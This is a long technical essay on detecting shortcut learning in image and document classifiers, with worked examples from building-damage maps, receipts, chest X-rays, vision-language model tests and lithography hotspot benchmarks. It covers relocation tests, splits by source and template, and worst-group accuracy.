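In floods, a model should use the water around a house to classify its damage, because the correct label depends on that water. xBD uses the four-level Joint Damage Scale, which counts water around a structure as minor damage, a building surrounded by water or mud as major damage, and a building at least partly covered by water or mud as destroyed. If a researcher moves a house from a flooded street to dry ground, its correct label changes, and the model's prediction should change too. Accordingly,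 the tight crop lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on floods but by only 0.01 on other disasters.

Before moving a target, a developer can check whether a person following the written labelling rules would give the new image the same label. If not, the part of the surroundings that changes the label belongs to the target pattern. Surroundings can correlate strongly with the label without being part of the target. After an earthquake, for example, damage to neighbouring buildings is a good predictor of a building's damage, but the damage scale doesn't use their condition as a criterion.

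The rules can also settle finer cases. On the scale, a volcanic flow near a building is minor damage and an encroaching flow is major damage. xBD includes eruptions, but Guo and colleagues set aside only the floods, so a few of the other buildings they moved may have needed a new label. Even in a flood, the scale refers to the water around the building, not the state of the house next door, so a developer could keep the water and exchange only the neighbouring houses. Copying a defect onto another wafer grid also leaves the correct label unchanged, as long as the defect keeps its position relative to the rim.

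### A plug-in that adds evidence from the building

Guo and colleagues used these results to design a plug-in for existing models. It adds two small networks and leaves the original model unchanged. One is the tight-crop model. The other receives the surroundings too, but learned from images in which the researchers had often exchanged them, and from a sample with extra weight on the exceptions. For each damage level c, the plug-in multiplies the probabilities from the three models and chooses the level with the largest product:

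p₁(c) × p₂(c) × p₃(c)

Suppose there are only two levels and the original model puts the probability of damage at 20%, the network trained on exchanged surroundings at 40% and the tight-crop model at 95%. The product for "damaged" is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076, and for "intact" it is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024. The prediction is "damaged", although two of the three models give "intact" a higher probability, because one confident model can outweigh two less certain ones.

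With the plug-in, the models misclassified 27% to 44% of the moved intact buildings as damaged, down from 73% to 87%. They recognised 42% to 54% of the moved damaged buildings, up from 11% to 23%. The gain on real exceptions was much smaller, with the average of the two results for isolated buildings rising by 2.6 to 6.6 points, mostly through fewer false alarms. One of the added networks had trained on pasted buildings, which may explain part of the large gain in the relocation test.

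Combining any three models tends to improve accuracy, so the researchers also added two ordinary networks to one model as a control. Macro-F1 rose about as much as with the plug-in, but the average for isolated buildings stayed at about 67%, compared with 70.1% with the plug-in. They switch the plug-in off for floods, where it would otherwise have lowered macro-F1 for five of the nine models.

They also tested the plug-in on İslahiye, which was not in the training data. Without it, three models found 1%, 32% and 31% of the destroyed buildings there, and with it they found 32%, 41% and 42%. There were only 72 such buildings, so these percentages are rough. On the outskirts, snow made the ground brighter in the second image, and one model classified 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged. The plug-in reduced this to two. The plug-in didn't improve detection of isolated damage in a collection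 where the post-disaster images come from radar. The models there found 8% to 12% of that damage without the plug-in and 7% to 11% with it.

### Seams and unnatural scenes

Cutting and pasting can leave a visible edge, light from the wrong side or an object of the wrong size. A classifier may respond to these instead of the new surroundings. The control with surroundings of the same type measures most of this effect, which can be large.

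Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, pasted 5,794 birds onto four backgrounds each, keeping every bird's position and size. They tested three models that classify a picture by matching it with short texts such as "a photo of a waterbird", and measured the margin, the difference between the scores for "waterbird" and "landbird". Switching between land and water moved the margin 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much on average as switching between backgrounds of the same type, so a same-type switch still caused 60% to 72% as much movement. The researchers had set a ratio of 1.5 as their threshold for a clear effect, and the third model missed it. Even so, a typical background made the models more accurate on birds from unusual surroundings in all 12 comparisons, and an untypical background made them less accurate on birds from typical surroundings in all 12.

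Guo and colleagues report no moves between streets of the same type, so their results lack this control. The opposite errors in the two directions partly make up for it. Both sets of buildings were pasted in the same way, so a seam that looked like damage would have increased reports of damage in both. But an odd-looking patch could also make a model ignore the building and rely on the street. The tight-crop model can't rule this out, because its input contained only pixels that the move left unchanged and never included the seam.

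A common way to hide the seam around a pasted target is Poisson blending, which adjusts the pasted pixels so that colour and brightness change smoothly across the edge. But this alters the target's own pixels, which the test was supposed to preserve. Some layouts avoid the problem; for example, a scratch can be copied die by die onto another wafer grid without leaving a seam. Pasting would not work for altered receipts, because a receipt with a pasted total is itself an altered receipt. The developer would instead have to print the same purchase in several shops' templates and then make the same alteration to each.

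Composites also stop being a fair test once a model has trained on them. In 2022, Melamed and colleagues pasted single damaged buildings into intact scenes, both to test models and to retrain them. The seven models that Guo and colleagues tested on these images found only 1% to 6% of the pasted buildings. A model retrained on such composites found 88%. On real images, it found 2.3 points more of the isolated damaged buildings but recognised 2.8 points fewer of the isolated intact ones, so the average for isolated buildings did not improve, and macro-F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.773. The model had apparently learned what the composites look like. A developer who trains on composites therefore needs real exceptions for the final test, even if there are only a few hundred.

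Researchers can also have an image generator paint a new scene around the object instead of pasting the object onto a new background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) used a generator to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of scene, such as a beach, a railway track or a kitchen. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with texts, was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Its accuracy barely fell for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others, so an average can hide the classes for which a model relies most on the background. Some of the drop may also come from damage done by the generator, because the original photographs were unedited. Comparing original pictures with random-background versions in ImageNet-9 has the same problem.

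Testing a second model on the same edited images can help separate the two effects. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared a version of CLIP with a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to classify a picture by choosing the text that lets it reconstruct the picture with the least error. The diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% on the original pictures to 76.8% with altered background colours and 72.4% with altered textures. With the background removed, it reached 81.3%, while CLIP reached 97.1%, about the same as its accuracy on the original pictures, so the objects must still have been recognisable. The diffusion classifier may have done worse because it adds up the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a large background contributes more to the decision than a small object.

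### Removing a cue inside the network

In *Inference Dynamics: Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed* (November 2026), Wang and Lu removed the cue from inside the network, at one layer and one location, while the input photograph still contained it. Their finding therefore doesn't rule out exchanging backgrounds as a way to learn what a classifier uses.

They started with pairs of images, for example a bird in front of water and the same bird without the water. They ran the network on both and stored the values at every layer. Then they ran it on the original again, but at one chosen layer replaced the values at the water's location with those from the image without water. The remaining layers computed the prediction as usual. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

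W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score without the cue)

If the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the water, 5 without it and 7.4 after the replacement, W is (8 − 7.4)/(8 − 5), or 0.2, which means the replacement has undone a fifth of the water's effect.

W was high in the early layers. Deeper in the network, information about the cue had spread to other locations, so replacing the values at its original location had little effect. Wang and Lu call this lock-in. In both an older convolutional network and a vision transformer, it happened in 86% to 93% of the pairs, typically about 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

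The exchanged-background test isn't affected, because it changes the photograph before any layer has processed it. Wang and Lu included only pairs in which removing the cue from the image lowered the score. But developers who test a network by blanking out the background's location in a late layer may see the same prediction even though the classifier relied on the background, because the information has already moved elsewhere.

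### Vision-language models

Vision-language models connect pictures with text. Some, like those in the bird experiment, only score how well a picture fits a description, while others answer questions in words. A developer can use either kind as a classifier without collecting a training sample, but then has no sample to check for confounds. Changing the test images is one of the few ways left to look for them.

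Reliance on the background also affects which pictures such a model classifies. Developers often let a classifier abstain when its margin is small. Sahoo and colleagues set this threshold so that their models would classify about 80% of the bird pictures. For the combination of bird and background that was classified least often, the share classified was 13 to 22 points below the average. Using the highest score instead of the margin reduced this gap to 4 to 6 points, but raised the error rate among classified pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, with 60 kinds of object in six contexts, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points, so it isn't a general remedy.

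Real photographs of objects in unexpected places avoid seams. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about photographs, such as whether there is a bat on a baseball field. They kept each photograph and its correct answer, but asked about a different object whose presence or absence was unexpected, such as a vehicle on the field or a sheep missing from a rural scene with a cow. GPT-5's macro-F1 fell from 100 to about 61, and three smaller models fell from at least 96 to about 58, where guessing would give about 50. But the new objects may be smaller or partly hidden. In a larger set of 2,000 questions, where GPT-5 scored 78.6, the unexpected objects came from the smaller half of the objects in each picture, so size may account for some of the errors. Pasting keeps the object the same but risks a seam, so an effect that appears with both methods is more credible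 than either result alone.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, generated whole scenes, such as a wooden boat in a bathroom, and wrote six questions about each. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models they tested, scored 62.3% on objects in unlikely settings and 86.1% on ordinary scenes. Each picture gets the score of its worst answer, which magnifies differences in accuracy. If errors were independent, 97.5% accuracy per question would give a score of 86%, and 92.4% would give 62%. The two sets also contain different pictures, so the surroundings aren't all that changed. Another weakness is that the models averaged over 95% on the ordinary set's common-sense questions even after the researchers had replaced every picture with noise.

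*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers 124 kinds of misleading cue, and the best of 15 models answered 37.1% of its questions correctly. But the researchers built it from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, reversed the test by changing the target and keeping the familiar context. For example, they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma and asked models to count the stripes or legs. Five leading models of the time counted correctly in all the unmodified pictures but averaged 17.1% accuracy on the modified ones. About three quarters of their answers matched the familiar version. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.1%. For flags, boards and other abstract images, this sometimes meant redrawing the background to look very different, so the gain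 can't be attributed to removing the scenery alone.

One of their tasks used a grid that the models can't have memorised. Each cell held circles or tally marks, and the number per cell rose steadily from the edge to the centre, except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly 22.4% of the time. In 43.5% of cases they gave the number that the surrounding pattern implied, much as the damage models labelled an intact house in a ruined street as damaged.

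Newer models still make such errors, although the background seems to matter less. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears or four. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5, one of the newest models tested, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the edited pictures by only 4.3 points. The models may have been responding mainly to the animal rather than the scenery, since a sharp leg or ear is often enough to identify the species. These scores are for quick answers, but letting four of the models reason first raised their accuracy on the edited pictures by an average of only 3.8 points.

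The effect also depends on the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures and 15.1% of the edited ones, but on industrial images its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 85.1% after editing.

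## Splitting the test data by source, template and cue

Pasting a target into a new scene can leave a seam, and the developer then has to separate the seam's effect from the scene's. Grouping unedited images by source, template or cue avoids this problem. The developer can keep all images from each source or template on the same side of the train-test split, so that the test set contains only sources or templates absent from the training data. The developer can also divide the test images by label and suspected cue, and report accuracy for each combination.

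### Receipts from familiar shops

Tolani split the data by source when grouping wafers by lot, and Shaya applied the same idea by changing the scene in radar images. After such a split, the developer trains a new classifier and compares its score with the score on a random split. The difference estimates how much of the random-split score depended on sources the classifier had seen in training.

Laatiri and colleagues re-split two standard collections, SROIE (1,000 receipts) and FUNSD (forms). The models they tested label each word on a page, for example as part of the shop's name or the total, rather than classifying the whole image. A field counts as correct only if all its words have the right label.

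SROIE's official split puts 650 receipts in training and 350 in the test without regard to the shop, and 75% of the test receipts share a template with a training receipt. The researchers grouped the receipts by business and kept each business on one side. Forms have no shop name to group by, but their printed questions stay the same whoever fills them in. For two forms A and B, the researchers therefore calculated

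overlap(A, B) = questions that appear on both forms / questions on the longer form

If one form has 20 questions, another has 25, and they share 18, the overlap is 18/25, or 0.72. Dividing by the longer form's count prevents a false match when all of a short form's questions also appear on a long one. The researchers compared several thresholds with groups they had made by hand and settled on 0.7. By this measure, 8 of the 50 test forms in FUNSD (16%) shared a template with a training form.

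On SROIE, the mean F1 of 14 models fell from 94.3 to 85.6 after the re-split. The best model on the official split, LayoutLMv2-large, fell from 96.6 to 88.0, and LiLT rose from fourth to first with 89.4. The choice of split can therefore change which model a developer would deploy. On FUNSD, models that use only the text lost 3.5 points on average, and models that also use the position of the words lost 0.5.

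The SROIE re-split removes two advantages at once, familiar templates and familiar shops, and the loss of both contributes to the drop. A model could memorise a shop's name and address, two of the four fields, without using the template.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *VRDU*, held the amount of training data constant while changing the split. They trained four models on 200 documents to extract fields, then tested them on either familiar or new templates. On new templates, F1 was 13 to 27 points lower for foreign agents' registration forms, but less than one point lower for invoices and receipts for political advertisements. The registration forms had only three templates, so the models were trained on two and tested on the third, whereas the advertising documents had many. Training on more templates may have taught the models rules that don't depend on any one template, although the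 two collections also differ in other ways.

Newer language models appear to depend less on familiar templates. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, worked with the text of synthetic Spanish invoices. An older method had a precision of 91.9% on templates from its training set and 67.2% on a new one. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, given three example invoices in the prompt, reached 95.2% and 91.5% on templates not used in the examples. The two studies used different new templates, so the comparison is only rough.

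### Document classifiers on pages from elsewhere

RVL-CDIP is the standard collection for classifying whole pages. It has 400,000 scans of 16 types, such as letters, invoices and résumés, all from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and none newer than 2006. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) searched for test pages with a copy or a page of the same template in the training set. They found one for 35.2% of test pages, including 82% of specifications and 4% of handwritten pages. These figures are minimums, because the search missed about one in six matches in a hand-checked sample. The validation set had almost the same share, so drawing another random split wouldn't help.

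The identification codes on the pages are also a confound. The parties stamped a code on nearly every page during the lawsuits, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to be of the same type. A classifier given only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, against about 6% by chance.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five models on the standard test set, the same set without the matching pages, the same set with the codes erased, and RVL-CDIP-N, a set of 1,002 mostly newer pages from other sources. Every model except SigLIP, which matches images with texts, was trained on RVL-CDIP.

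| Model | Standard test | No matching pages | Codes erased | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 66.6 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 71.2 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 89.4 | 90.9 | 86.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and positions) | 94.8 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 83.7 |
| SigLIP (not trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 92.3 |

SigLIP serves as a control for difficulty. If the pages in a column were simply harder, SigLIP should have lost accuracy too, but it gained in all three columns. Its large gain on the other sources has ordinary explanations, because the researchers included only clear examples in that set, while about a tenth of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong. The control isn't perfect, since two of the four language models that had never trained on the collection lost more than two points when the matching pages were removed.

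Larson, Lim and colleagues had already reported the drop on other sources in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022), for which they built RVL-CDIP-N. The accuracy of their version of DiT fell from 93.3% to 78.6%, and five other models fell further. Many of the new pages had never been on paper, so the researchers suspected that the classifiers depended on scanner noise. But adding artificial noise lowered DiT's accuracy by eight points and changed that of the other five by less than two in either direction, which is evidence against that explanation.

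The stamped codes don't explain the drop either. When Larson and Leach erased them from the training pages as well, the image models' accuracy on the other sources changed by −3.4 to +0.2 points. Correcting the training labels raised that accuracy by 10 to 16 points, but it was still 9 to 20 points lower than on the standard test. A developer who had found the codes and then measured the drop might well have blamed the codes for it.

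The drop in accuracy on new sources can be larger when the images also differ in other ways. RVL-CDIP consists mostly of first pages, and *Beyond Document Page Classification* (2023) tested DiT on later pages of the same documents. Using the second page instead of the first lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 87.3% on the original source, but from 78.8% to 64.9% on the new ones.

Testing on the new pages can also reverse a comparison between training methods. *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025) trained the same model on 1,600 RVL-CDIP pages, either by showing it the right labels or by rewarding correct answers. Training with labels gave higher accuracy on the standard test, but training with rewards gave slightly higher accuracy on the new pages in RVL-CDIP-N.

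### Accuracy by label and cue

A classifier can have high average accuracy on a new source and still fail on one kind of image. LayoutLMv3 was right on 83.7% of the pages from other sources, but Larson and Leach found that, across three training runs, it recognised only 16% to 31% of the handwritten ones. A developer can look for a shortcut by dividing the test set by the suspected cue as well as the label. With two labels and two backgrounds, this gives four groups, and the lowest of the four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy.

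The usual benchmark for this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water so that 95% of the training birds were in their usual habitat. In the test set, half the birds of each type were on land and half on water.

The table compares two classifiers. One uses only the background. The other's group accuracies are invented, but chosen to match the 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues reported for a network with standard training.

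| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures | Background rule | Example network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% | 95% |
| Average, weighted by training pictures | | | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 60% |

The averages differ by only 2.3 points, although one classifier ignores the bird and the other usually recognises it. They also depend on how the groups are weighted. With the mix in the actual test pictures, the background rule would score 50% and the example network about 91%. A developer who reports an average therefore needs to state the mix of groups used to calculate it. Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on the mix.

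As with the isolated buildings, the images in the worst group may be harder to recognise. To check, the developer can compare groups with the same label. In the example, waterbirds score 35 points lower on land than on water, and landbirds score 9 points lower on water than on land. A classifier that uses the background as a shortcut should show both drops, as this one does. If waterbirds scored 60% on both backgrounds, the cause would more likely be the birds themselves.

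For the altered receipts, the groups would be the altered and genuine receipts from each shop. If every altered receipt came from one restaurant and every genuine one from elsewhere, the groups for genuine receipts from that restaurant and altered receipts from other shops would be empty. A classifier that had learned only the restaurant's template could then have perfect worst-group accuracy over the remaining groups. The developer has to find receipts for the empty groups before worst-group accuracy can show whether the classifier detects alterations. Guo and colleagues could form such a group from damaged buildings among intact ones.

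### The pneumonia classifier and the hospitals

Medical researchers have used both kinds of split to study X-ray classifiers whose predictions depend on the hospital. The best-known example is the pneumonia detector that responded to the technicians' metal tokens. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues described it in 2018 in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the other two.

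A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the same two sites, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the images from the two training sites only by how common pneumonia was at each site, without looking at the lungs, gave 0.861, so the 0.931 is less impressive than it looks. Other networks correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of X-rays from each training site, so the images contained this information.

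To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered, the researchers selected training sets that differed only in those rates. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one site as at the other, the model scored higher on the two training sites than it had with equal rates, but not on Indiana. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the original drop, because the Indiana images stayed the same and so can't have become harder.

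Later studies found the same problem with other diseases. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came largely from different sources. In one experiment, the area under the curve fell from above 0.99 on images from the training sources to about 0.70 on images from other hospitals.

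Adding a hospital to the training data can make a classifier worse. Compton, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2023 in *When More is Less*, using four collections of chest X-rays and nine labels. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on one of them. The researchers attribute this to a link between hospital and disease that a model can't learn from a single hospital, but that appears when a developer combines hospitals with different disease rates.

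### How many images and how many sources

The groups that reveal most about a shortcut are usually the smallest. For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the test by Larson and colleagues, DiT recognised 41% of the specification pages from new sources, but there were only 61 such pages. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59/61), or about 12 points, so the interval runs from 29% to 53%. A group with 60% accuracy would need about 370 images to narrow the margin to 5 points.

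Choosing the worst of many small groups adds a further error. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of 20 groups, and each group has 61 test images. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies would average about 70%. A developer can avoid this error by finding the worst group on one set of images and measuring its accuracy on another.

A test set with many images may still give an imprecise estimate of accuracy if the images come from few sources. *FormStruct-Bench* (Ban, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 versions of each of 70 form templates, with different entries and image quality, and puts all versions of a template on the same side of the train-test split. The test set has 1,100 images but only 11 templates. If a model scored 80% and the images were independent, the margin of error would be 2.4 points. If the model either succeeded or failed on all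 the images of a template, the test set would in effect have 11 observations, and the margin would be ten times as large. The true margin lies between these two, and resampling whole templates instead of single images would give a better estimate of it.

Keeping templates together also left gaps in the test set. Government and immigration forms make up 27% of the training templates and business forms 16%, but the test set includes neither kind. Ban and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the kinds of form it does include.

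### Unrecorded sources and harder images

A split by source is possible only if somebody recorded the source or it can be worked out from the images. The overlap formula for forms and the search for matching pages in RVL-CDIP both reconstructed missing records. Such methods can miss matches, and any missed template left on both sides of the split inflates the score. A split by cue also needs a record of the cue.

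The new sources must also not be used to adapt or choose the classifier. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends separate results for known and unseen templates, and warns that samples used to adapt a system to an institution are no longer an untouched test of it. If a developer tries ten classifiers on the held-out shops and keeps the best, its score on those shops will tend to be too high because they influenced the choice.

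Holding out a source can also fail to reveal a shortcut that works in every source. Suppose, much as in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, that 90% of the animals in one country stood on their typical ground and 80% did in another. A classifier that relies on the ground would be only 10 percentage points less accurate in the second country. Dividing the test set by animal and ground would still expose the shortcut.

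A drop in performance on a new source or template isn't always a sign of a shortcut. A new hospital may have sicker patients or blurrier X-rays, and a new template may be harder to read. In *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that converts pages into structured text. On 10,000 pages with layouts absent from its training data, its F1 was 0.37. When the researchers trained it to use a list of the page's parts from a separate detector, F1 rose to 0.92. The text was evidently legible, and the model had mainly failed to identify the layout. A model can fail to generalise in this way without having learned a false link between a cue and a label.

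A model that never trained on the original source, like SigLIP in the table above, can help separate these explanations. If no such model exists, the developer can train a second classifier of the same design on part of the new source, with the same number of images per class, and test both on the rest. If both do badly, the new images are probably harder. If the second does well, the images contain enough information and the original classifier failed to use it. But the second classifier may have learned a shortcut specific to the new source, so its score also needs a breakdown by label and cue.

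## Testing with near misses and unfamiliar patterns

A classifier can pass most of the tests described so far and still not recognise its target. Suppose a developer trains one on photographs of cows and of empty fields, and it learns to answer "cow" whenever a picture contains a large four-legged animal. That rule still works when someone pastes the cow onto a beach or when the pictures come from another country. It fails on a horse because the training pictures contained no horses, so the classifier never had to distinguish them from cows.

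The choice of negative examples, meaning images without the target, therefore helps determine what a classifier learns. If the sample has 1,000 cows and 1,000 empty fields, a rule that labels any four-legged animal a cow is always right, and it would also score 100% on a test set held out at random from that sample. If 500 of the fields contain a horse, the rule's accuracy falls to 75%, so training favours a rule that separates cows from horses.

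### Uranium containers and other cylinders

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, ran into this problem with containers for uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel. Real photographs are scarce, so the researchers generated synthetic images to train classifiers for international nuclear inspections. *But it Looks so Real!* (Gastelum, Shead and Marshall, 2022) reports that the positive examples showed a container in front of a real scene, and the negative examples showed only the scene. The trained networks identified any cylindrical object in a real photograph as a uranium container.

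The researchers added barrels, paint cans, gas cylinders, propane tanks and water tanks to the negatives. False positives fell a lot, and the share of real containers that the networks recognised fell by less. The paper gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether the gain outweighed the loss. The researchers found another gap in the negatives when they trained detectors, which draw a box around each object. The detectors often labelled people as containers, because the real photographs included people and the synthetic ones didn't.

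Gastelum and colleagues blame the models, not the data, because a person can recognise such a container without first studying paint cans. But "any cylinder" was a correct rule for every image in the original training set, and changing the data reduced the errors. They also warn that nobody can supply an example of every object that might resemble the target, and that objection is harder to answer.

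### Patterns that print badly

Chip makers use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography. The features are now smaller than the wavelength of the light, so neighbouring shapes affect how each one prints. A hotspot is a pattern that obeys the design rules but is likely to print badly. For example, two wires may merge, or one may become so thin that it breaks. Chip makers want to find hotspots before they make the masks for printing, because later corrections are expensive. Simulating the printing is accurate but slow, so researchers train classifiers to sort small clips of a layout into hotspots and harmless patterns. A hotspot and a harmless pattern can differ by only a few nanometres.

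The usual benchmark has been ICCAD-2012, a collection from a pattern-matching contest. *Machine Learning-Based Hotspot Detection* (Reddy, Madkour and Makris, 2019) tested how hard it was by building a simple classifier. Its input was a list of numbers describing how densely the shapes filled different parts of each clip. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Averaged over the benchmark's five parts, it found 98.0% of the hotspots and raised false alarms on 0.07% of the harmless patterns. The published averages for three deep networks ranged from 97.7% to 98.9% for hotspots found and from 0.07% to 0.23% for false alarms. Two of the networks had no result for one part, but without that part the simple classifier still found 97.6% of the hotspots.

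This shows that a classifier can score about 98% on ICCAD-2012 without measuring the fine geometry, but it doesn't show that the deep networks relied on density. Reddy, Xanthopoulos and Makris (2020) note in *On Improving Hotspot Detection Through Synthetic Pattern-Based Database Enhancement* that density figures miss the small variations that can turn a hotspot into a harmless pattern.

### What the deep networks missed

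Reddy, Madkour and Makris then built a new benchmark, ICCAD-2019, with 467 hotspots and 17,758 harmless patterns for training. One of its two test sets includes 164 hotspots that look unlike any in the training set. The other has 64,310 hotspots and 65,523 harmless patterns, all chosen to be very similar to known hotspots, so the harmless ones are near misses. The researchers trained two of the deep networks on the new training set, using the published code. The later network extends the earlier one. The table gives the results in per cent.

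| Test patterns | Hotspots found (2017 network) | False alarms (2017 network) | Hotspots found (2018 network) | False alarms (2018 network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAD-2012, published results | 98.0 | 0.23 | 97.7 | 0.10 |
| ICCAD-2019, first test set | 67.8 | 2.0 | 77.0 | 4.1 |
| The 164 distant hotspots in that set | 14.0 | – | 1.2 | – |
| ICCAD-2019, near-miss test set | 99.4 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.5 |

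The networks flagged almost every pattern in the near-miss set, so their high detection rate is little evidence that they can tell hotspots from harmless patterns. Both networks have a balanced accuracy of about 51%, which is the average of the share of hotspots flagged and the share of harmless patterns left unflagged. Flagging every pattern would score 50%.

The jump in false alarms may be smaller than the table suggests, because the ICCAD-2012 figures come from the networks' original publications. *Boundary-Only Layout Encoding for Lithography Hotspot Detection*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, lists 3,535 false alarms among 13,503 harmless ICCAD-2012 patterns for what appears to be the 2018 network, a rate of 26% compared with 0.10% in the table. The networks may have been trained differently or used different thresholds for flagging a pattern. A rise from 26% to 97.5% would still be large.

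The 2017 network found 23 of the 164 distant hotspots, and the 2018 network found 2. Both put the rest in the harmless class, which made up 97% of the training set. A coin toss would have found about half, so these results don't fit Reddy and colleagues' claim that any classifier would be guessing at random on such patterns. The 2018 network flagged distant hotspots less often than it flagged harmless patterns. In the researchers' plot, the distant hotspots form two groups, so they provide much less evidence than 164 independent cases would. One recurring pattern could explain why the 2017 network found more.

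The researchers attribute the drop on the first test set mainly to these distant hotspots. That explanation fits the results of the 2018 network, which found 92% of the other 837 hotspots. But the 2017 network found only 78% of those 837, and more than half of the hotspots it missed were among them. This may be because there were only about a third as many training hotspots as in ICCAD-2012.

### Measuring distance from the training data

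Reddy and colleagues used principal component analysis to decide which hotspots were distant. From the many numbers that describe each pattern, this method finds the direction in which the training patterns vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. They plotted the training and test hotspots along the first three directions and looked for test hotspots far from the rest. They give no numerical threshold for distance.

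The squared distance between two patterns is the sum of their squared differences along all n directions:

d² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … + dₙ²

The plot shows only the first three terms, so it can understate the distance between patterns. If two patterns differ by 1 along the first direction and by 10 along the twentieth, they are about 10 apart, but the plot puts them 1 apart. Patterns that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full set of numbers, but patterns that look close may also be far apart. The plot is therefore good evidence that the 164 hotspots are unusual, but weaker evidence for the researchers' other claim, that ICCAD-2012 contains no such hotspots. An unfamiliar pattern may differ from the training patterns along directions in which they hardly vary, and the plot leaves those directions out.

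The distance also depends on which numbers describe the pattern. If they record only density, two patterns can look almost identical in the plot even when a narrow gap makes one a hotspot. In *A Lightweight Heterogeneous Graph Embedding Framework for Hotspot Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training and test hotspots using the numbers inside trained networks. They calculated how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. But they first reduced the numbers to two dimensions, which can also hide differences. A developer can avoid this by using the full set of numbers to measure each test image's distance to its nearest training example, then comparing that with the usual distance between neighbouring training examples.

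### Training on variants of known hotspots

Near misses can also serve as training examples. Reddy, Madkour and Makris trained a classifier from an earlier study on the ICCAD-2019 training set plus synthetic variants of its known hotspots. On the near-miss test set, the classifier found 89.0% of the hotspots and raised false alarms on 21.1% of the harmless patterns. For every 1,000 hotspots and 1,000 near misses, it would raise about 767 fewer false alarms than the 2017 network but miss about 105 more hotspots. A factory might not want that trade-off, since a hotspot that reaches production can cost far more than an unnecessary check.

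This comparison changes the classifier along with the training data. Reddy, Xanthopoulos and Makris isolated the effect of the data by training the same classifiers with and without variants of the hotspots, using layouts for a 45-nanometre process. The original training set had 100,000 patterns, including 1,932 hotspots. To make a variant, a program moved some edges of the shapes in a hotspot by small random distances and discarded the result if it broke the design rules. A lithography simulator then determined whether the variant was still a hotspot. They added about 200 variants per hotspot, roughly half of which were not hotspots.

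In their example, a narrow gap between two shapes causes a short circuit. A classifier trained only on this hotspot can't learn which of the hotspot's many measurements matters, so it also flags a copy with a wider gap. If the training set includes that harmless copy, the classifier can learn that the gap matters. But it may still flag another copy in which the gap is narrow and a wider shape prevents the fault. Each harmless variant can reveal one more measurement that affects the outcome.

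The table gives their results as percentages, with false alarms as a share of harmless patterns. The complete layouts are three chip designs that the researchers kept out of training.

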